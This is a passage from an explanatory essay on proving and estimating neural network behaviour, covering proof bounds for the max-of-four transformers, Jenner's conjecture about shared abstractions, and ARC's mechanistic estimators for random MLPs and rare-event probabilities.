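However, the theorem is about accuracy, and it would still be true if the explanation were wrong, because the explanation only suggests what to calculate. A high bound from a short proof is good evidence that the explanation captures what produces the right answers, but a low bound can result from a wrong explanation or from crude calculations. These proofs also don't cover interventions, so they don't establish a causal abstraction.

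Gross and colleagues have since applied the approach to networks that learned modular addition and group operations. Unlike the max-of-four models, these networks have MLP layers.

### Why unexplained parts loosen the bound

A component that the explanation ignores still affects the output. Causal scrubbing gives it values from random inputs, whereas a proof has to assume the worst-case values. In the max-of-four models, one part of the attention calculation depends on a number's position in the list. Setting this part to zero left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. A proof can't drop this part without showing that it doesn't matter for any input.

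Bounds get looser when we take the worst case of each part separately. Suppose an output is f + g, where f = 10y, g = −10y + r, y is 0 or 1, and r is an unexplained value between −1 and 1. The sum equals r, so it is never below −1. But the lowest value of f is 0 and the lowest value of g is −11, so adding the separate minimums gives a bound of −11. The sum can't actually reach −11, because f is lowest when y is 0 and g is lowest when y is 1.

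If we know that g is −10y on average, we can move this part to f before taking the minimums. The first term is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, so we recover the correct bound. Omitting this step, as in the last row of the table, halves the proven accuracy without shortening the proof.

Small errors in several parts can also build up. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they tried to save work by approximating each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst combination of errors. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer gave a useful guarantee of accuracy.

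The worst case can be far from the typical one because errors can partly cancel. A hundred errors of size 0.01 can add up to 1, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it can show from the weights that the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable and largely understood but still have no short proof of its accuracy.

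### Does a short proof require shared structure?

In *Research agenda*, Jenner conjectures that if there is a short proof that two circuits always give the same outputs, the proof essentially works by showing that the circuits are structurally very similar. In other words, it uses an abstraction that they share. This would suggest why understanding and short proofs might go together, and it would support his broader hypothesis about why it helps to approximate a computation's internal structure.

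He admitted that the conjecture was very informal and that stating it precisely might be most of the work. He wouldn't have been surprised if every reasonable version were false, though he guessed that it often holds for the circuits and programs people encounter in practice.

In the equality task, the obvious circuit and the one with the wrong pairing agree on all inputs of 0 and 1. We can prove this by tracking the number of ones as each circuit replaces pairs of values with the results of comparing them. Two equal values become a 1 and two different values become a 0, so each comparison switches the number of ones between even and odd. Each circuit makes three comparisons, so it outputs 1 exactly when the input has an even number of ones.

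This short proof uses a shared abstraction in which the state is either "even" or "odd" and changes at every step. But the abstraction omits which objects each circuit compares, which is exactly where the two circuits differ. If sharing this abstraction is enough to make the circuits structurally similar, the pair doesn't refute the conjecture, but we learn little about the algorithm from it. The pair is a counterexample if structural similarity also requires matching comparisons.

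The work on max-of-four is the closest evidence since then, but it is indirect. It compares a network with a definition of the right answer, whereas the conjecture is about two circuits. It shows that knowing a network's structure can shorten a proof, but not that every short proof has to use such knowledge.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its approach gives up certainty by using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation and fill the gaps with plausible but unproven assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent unless we know of a connection. For the hundred errors above, this gives a typical total of 0.1 instead of a guaranteed limit of 1. The estimate can be wrong, and anyone who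 finds a connection can use it to improve the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, illustrates this with prime factors. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers, and 600 score +1 and 400 score −1, for a total of 200. Ordinary sampling estimates the average as 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator may instead assume that each unchecked number is equally likely to score +1 or −1, independently of the others. It then estimates 200/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

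Nobody has proved the independence assumption. ARC is betting that whenever such an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason that someone could add to the estimator. Jenner noticed that this belief resembles his conjecture, since two circuits that always agree might do so because they share an abstraction.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

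#### Results for random networks

The main result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of a network with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

The method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer, much as a verifier tracks intervals. For H1 and H2, the first step is exact. If A1 and A2 are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, their difference is normal with variance 2. H1 and H2 then each average 1/√π, about 0.56, and p averages about 1.13. After the ReLU, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution, so the method also tracks cumulants. These describe the activations' averages, how they vary together and, at higher orders, how their distribution departs from a normal one.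 Tracking higher orders takes more computation and, in a sufficiently wide network, gives a better estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width. This holds when the target error is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem averages over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

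In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it estimated the probability that an output exceeded a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 samples. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to show up in testing.

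#### The step to trained networks

Heuristic arguments are meant for systems too large for proofs, but these results are for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random during training. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier project that tested methods on transformers with one to four layers. The methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling but not the best black-box methods.

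The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, again for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that estimation for trained networks is the ultimate goal and is "remarkably hard".

To handle a trained network, an estimator would need to know what training has added to the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. This may be necessary because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. Any method that examines only the finished weights would fail on a network scrambled this way. The post also says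 that mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the original uses proposed for abstractions, is mostly on hold, and that the post's author can't yet explain how it would work.

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, distinguishes two assumptions behind this programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
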